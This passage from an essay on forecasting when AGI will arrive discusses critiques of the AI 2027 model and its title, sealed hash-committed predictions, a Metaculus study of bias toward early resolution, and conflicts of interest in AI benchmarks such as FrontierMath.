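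Because the models were public, a pseudonymous critic called titotal could examine the code and find an assumption that someone reading only the story would have missed. In one version, the length of the tasks that AI could do kept doubling, and each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 50 months, so the model predicts that AI will be able to do infinitely long tasks in just over four years, even if it starts with tasks that take a few seconds. titotal thought there was too little justification for a curve that made an early date almost inevitable.

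Kokotajlo and his co-authors kept revising their work. Provenance Brief's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a significant upgrade, released on 31 December 2025, with forecasts for milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's own estimate had moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and considered this a healthy response to evidence. By November 2026 the group's dates had moved earlier again.

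A community can hold forecasters who keep changing their dates to account by scoring their old forecasts as well as the new one, since they are all public. The direction of the changes also matters. Revisions in both directions are less suspicious than a date that moves a year later every year, because a forecaster should have expected that pattern and chosen a later date at the start.

### The title of AI 2027

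Yudkowsky objected to the title of AI 2027 more than to the model. He thought the authors were "pretending to be a prophet". In his view, this would damage credibility when 2027 came, and it gave them a short-term gain while disadvantaging people who behaved more cooperatively. He hadn't told them so before publication because he didn't expect it to have any effect. Kokotajlo answered that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky noted that his silence may have been a mistake.

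A member of the team added that AI 2027 was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, and that the team had said so clearly on its website. The year was roughly their mode, the single most likely year, which can be much earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and every later year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85 percent chance that AGI will not arrive that year. A reader who sees only the title cannot know this, just as readers of Taylor's title could miss her disclaimers.

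A commenter who thought AGI would probably take longer defended the title because no alternative would have attracted as much attention. This supports Taylor's claim that early dates are rewarded, but the authors published their probabilities, so readers can easily see how far the title goes beyond them.

Kokotajlo at first remembered that he had preferred the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like" for a while. The team had surveyed its members when it chose the title, so he looked up his answers. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" was third. If someone can misremember within a year which title he wanted for his own work, recollections of what other people believed in 2017 deserve a lot of caution.

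### Sealed predictions

Publishing a model doesn't help forecasters who think their reasons are dangerous. One participant in the LessWrong thread responded to the story of the confidential talk in 2018 by wishing that people would more often publish "hashes" of beliefs they couldn't share. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a text. Anyone with the text can calculate the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different string.

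A forecaster can therefore write down a prediction and the reasons for it, publish only the hash, and reveal the text years later. Readers then run the program on the text and check that the result matches the published hash. The text needs to include a long random number, because otherwise a reader could guess the text. A sentence that gives a percentage and a year might have only 5,000 plausible versions, which a computer could try in less than a second.

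The hosts of the 2018 talk could have sealed their timelines in this way without telling any rival that they took early AGI seriously. They could then have opened the text in 2025, so nobody would have had to rely on one listener's memory. Ord's curves were similar to a sealed prediction because he fixed them in 2017 and revealed the medians eight years later, but readers have to trust that he reported them correctly.

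Sealing has a loophole. Someone could seal 20 predictions, one for each year from 2027 to 2046, and open only the one that came true. To prevent this, forecasters would have to state publicly how many predictions they had sealed and promise to open all of them by a certain date, perhaps leaving copies with a third party. Anyone who failed to open one would lose credibility.

A sealed prediction is also opened too late to help a donor who has to decide now. Partial disclosure or a trusted arbiter can give that donor some information immediately, whereas a hash of the prediction shows only that the forecaster has committed to something. Sealed predictions would still discourage people from claiming secret evidence they don't have, if those people expected to be around when the predictions were opened.

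### Rewards for being right early

Scoring can itself push forecasts towards early dates. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) compares predictions on two types of question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that awards points for accuracy. Some questions have an answer on a scheduled date, such as whether Republicans will control the Senate after an election. Others ask whether something will happen before a deadline, such as whether the French president will dissolve parliament before the end of his term. On these, "yes" can be proved right at any time, but "no" only at the deadline.

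Impatient forecasters have a reason to lean towards "yes" because it may bring them points sooner. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 20 percent chance of happening early, a 10 percent chance of happening just before the deadline, and a 70 percent chance of not happening. Their honest forecast is 30 percent. If they value early points 25 percent more than late ones, the early outcome counts as 25 instead of 20. The "yes" outcomes then add up to 35 out of 105, so the forecast they would value most is 33 percent.

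Hoga and Lehmann classified 2,005 questions by hand and used 775 with scheduled answers and 798 about events that could happen before the deadline. They included only questions whose deadlines had passed, because otherwise the sample would have contained too many events that happened surprisingly soon. For each of 202 active forecasters, they compared that person's forecasts on the two types of question, adjusting for differences in topic.

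| How often the events happened | Average forecast, scheduled answer | Average forecast, event could happen early |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | about 70% | 79% |

The difference is large, but impatience may not explain all of it. Half of the forecasts covered less than four months. For impatience to move an honest forecast from 70 to 79 percent, a forecaster would have to value early points about 60 percent more than points earned a few months later, and most people are far less impatient than that about money. People may also overestimate how soon dramatic things will happen.

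Hoga and Lehmann thought such a bias unlikely because the pattern reversed in a small group of questions asking whether something would *not* happen, where forecasts were too low. This shows that forecasters weren't just giving high numbers to every question, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because someone who overestimates the chance of a war will also underestimate the chance of peace.

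Whatever the cause, a question like "Will AGI arrive before 2040?" shares the feature associated with inflated forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to be stronger for distant deadlines, but they couldn't test this because most long-range questions are still open. Unlike the incentives Taylor described, this one requires no donors or loyal friends, only a wish to be proved right soon. Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious, so if this effect influenced them, other errors must have outweighed it.

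Hoga and Lehmann considered four remedies:

- Platforms could pay more for later answers, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster was.
- They could stop rewarding accuracy, but then forecasters would have less reason to be careful, and would still care about their reputations.
- Readers could correct the forecasts afterwards, if they knew the size of the bias.
- Platforms could ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and award no points before then.

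They preferred the last option because it is simple. For AGI, a platform might ask separately about 2030, 2035 and 2040 and score each answer only when its date came. The later answers would take years to score, and the public could still celebrate whoever was right first.

### No track record for AGI itself

All these methods test forecasters on something other than AGI. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 30 percent likely happen 30 percent of the time. Sarma and colleagues pointed out that nobody can be calibrated on AGI because no forecast of its arrival has yet been resolved. Someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may be bad at predicting something vaguer and more distant. There is also no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more in predicting AGI than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

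The reviewers also found that few people build models of when AGI will arrive, and that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. titotal's volunteer work on AI 2027 was an exception. The review itself is a limited check on the field. Language models drafted most of the text, though people directed and checked the work, and the reviewers received feedback from both Cotra and Kokotajlo.

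Milestones can also become unreliable once companies have a reason to reach them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which several forecasters have tried to predict AI scores, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Sarma and colleagues recommended that people outside the leading companies run such tests and keep some questions secret, and that forecasters be independent of the organisations they make predictions about.

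A forecast can also change what happens. A prediction of AGI in 2030 may fail because it persuades governments to slow development, or it could attract investors who help make it come true. Forecasters can partly deal with this by giving separate probabilities for different policies, such as one if development is paused and another if it isn't, though only the forecast for the policy that people adopt can be scored.

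Sarma and colleagues also suggested that decision-makers say in advance which events would make them reconsider. Their example was AI automating more than half of AI research, which would force people with long timelines to revise their assumptions. A funder could do the same for its grants by recording the probabilities it relied on and what would change them. Karnofsky is right that good decisions don't always require good predictions, but outsiders need to know what a funder believed at the time to judge whether its decisions made sense.
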